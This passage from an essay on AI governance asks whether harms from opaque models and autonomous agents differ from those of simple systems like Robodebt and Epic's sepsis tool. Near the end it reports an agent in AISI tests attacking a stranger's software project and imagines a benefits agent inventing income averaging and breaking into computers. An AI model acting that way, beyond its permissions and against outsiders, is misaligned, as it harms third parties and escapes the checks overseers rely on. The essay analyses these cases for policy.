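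The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It calls the evidence from risk scores "a relic of the 2010s AI debate", when a hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a single prediction tool. Language models have spread without such decisions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions. It argues that the least cautious users will determine how quickly AI spreads.

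This reply works better against the proposed remedies than against the diagnosis. If a doctor relies on a wrong answer from a chatbot, the harm still depends on how she used it. But no manager has approved the system, no one has run a pilot, and the patient may not know there is anything to appeal. The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes a different objection, that gradual early effects don't prove a technology is like earlier ones.

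### Why the known cases may mislead

Harms from simple systems are easier to prove. The Robodebt inquiry received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. Once it had established the facts, anyone could check the division. Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems partly because enough documentation was available. An unreadable model that treats people unfairly may leave no comparable evidence.

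The effect on the evidence could be large. Suppose 100 readable systems and 100 unreadable ones are doing harm, and investigators expose half of the readable ones but a tenth of the unreadable ones. The public will know of 50 readable systems and 10 unreadable ones, and may conclude that opacity has little to do with harm. Another reason most known cases involve readable systems is that institutions have mostly used simple models for important decisions, as Narayanan and Kapoor found. Neither fact shows which type is more dangerous per decision.

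Secrecy about how a system works can also let harm continue for longer. Epic released its sepsis tool in 2017 and claimed that it would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis at least 76% of the time. Outside researchers reported in 2021 that the real figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. By then hundreds of hospitals had used the tool. The rival view is compatible with secrecy having delayed the discovery, because companies and officials choose what to keep secret. It is harder to reconcile with faults that would stay hidden even after full disclosure.

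### When the tool chooses the steps

The rival view works best when people decide what a system does at each step. Australian officials decided to compare the records, average the earnings and send the letters, and could have stopped the harm by changing any one of those decisions. An agent receives a goal and some permissions, then chooses many of the steps itself. During AISI's tests in July 2026, an agent attacked a stranger's software project. Farrell and colleagues compare language models with library card catalogues, which cannot take such actions.

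Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people at AISI made a decision about use when they chose to connect the agent to the internet without watching it closely. That is true, but people need some idea of what the agent might do to make such a decision well.

Suppose a benefits office gives an agent access to tax and benefit records and tells it to recover as much overpaid money as possible. The agent might come up with income averaging without any official choosing it. A rule that the office must prove every debt would still protect claimants, whether or not anyone could explain the agent's choice. The rule works because the office has to deal with a claimant before it can take her money, and a court can make it pay her back. These protections don't work when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a hearing and an appeal can't make stolen data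 secret again.
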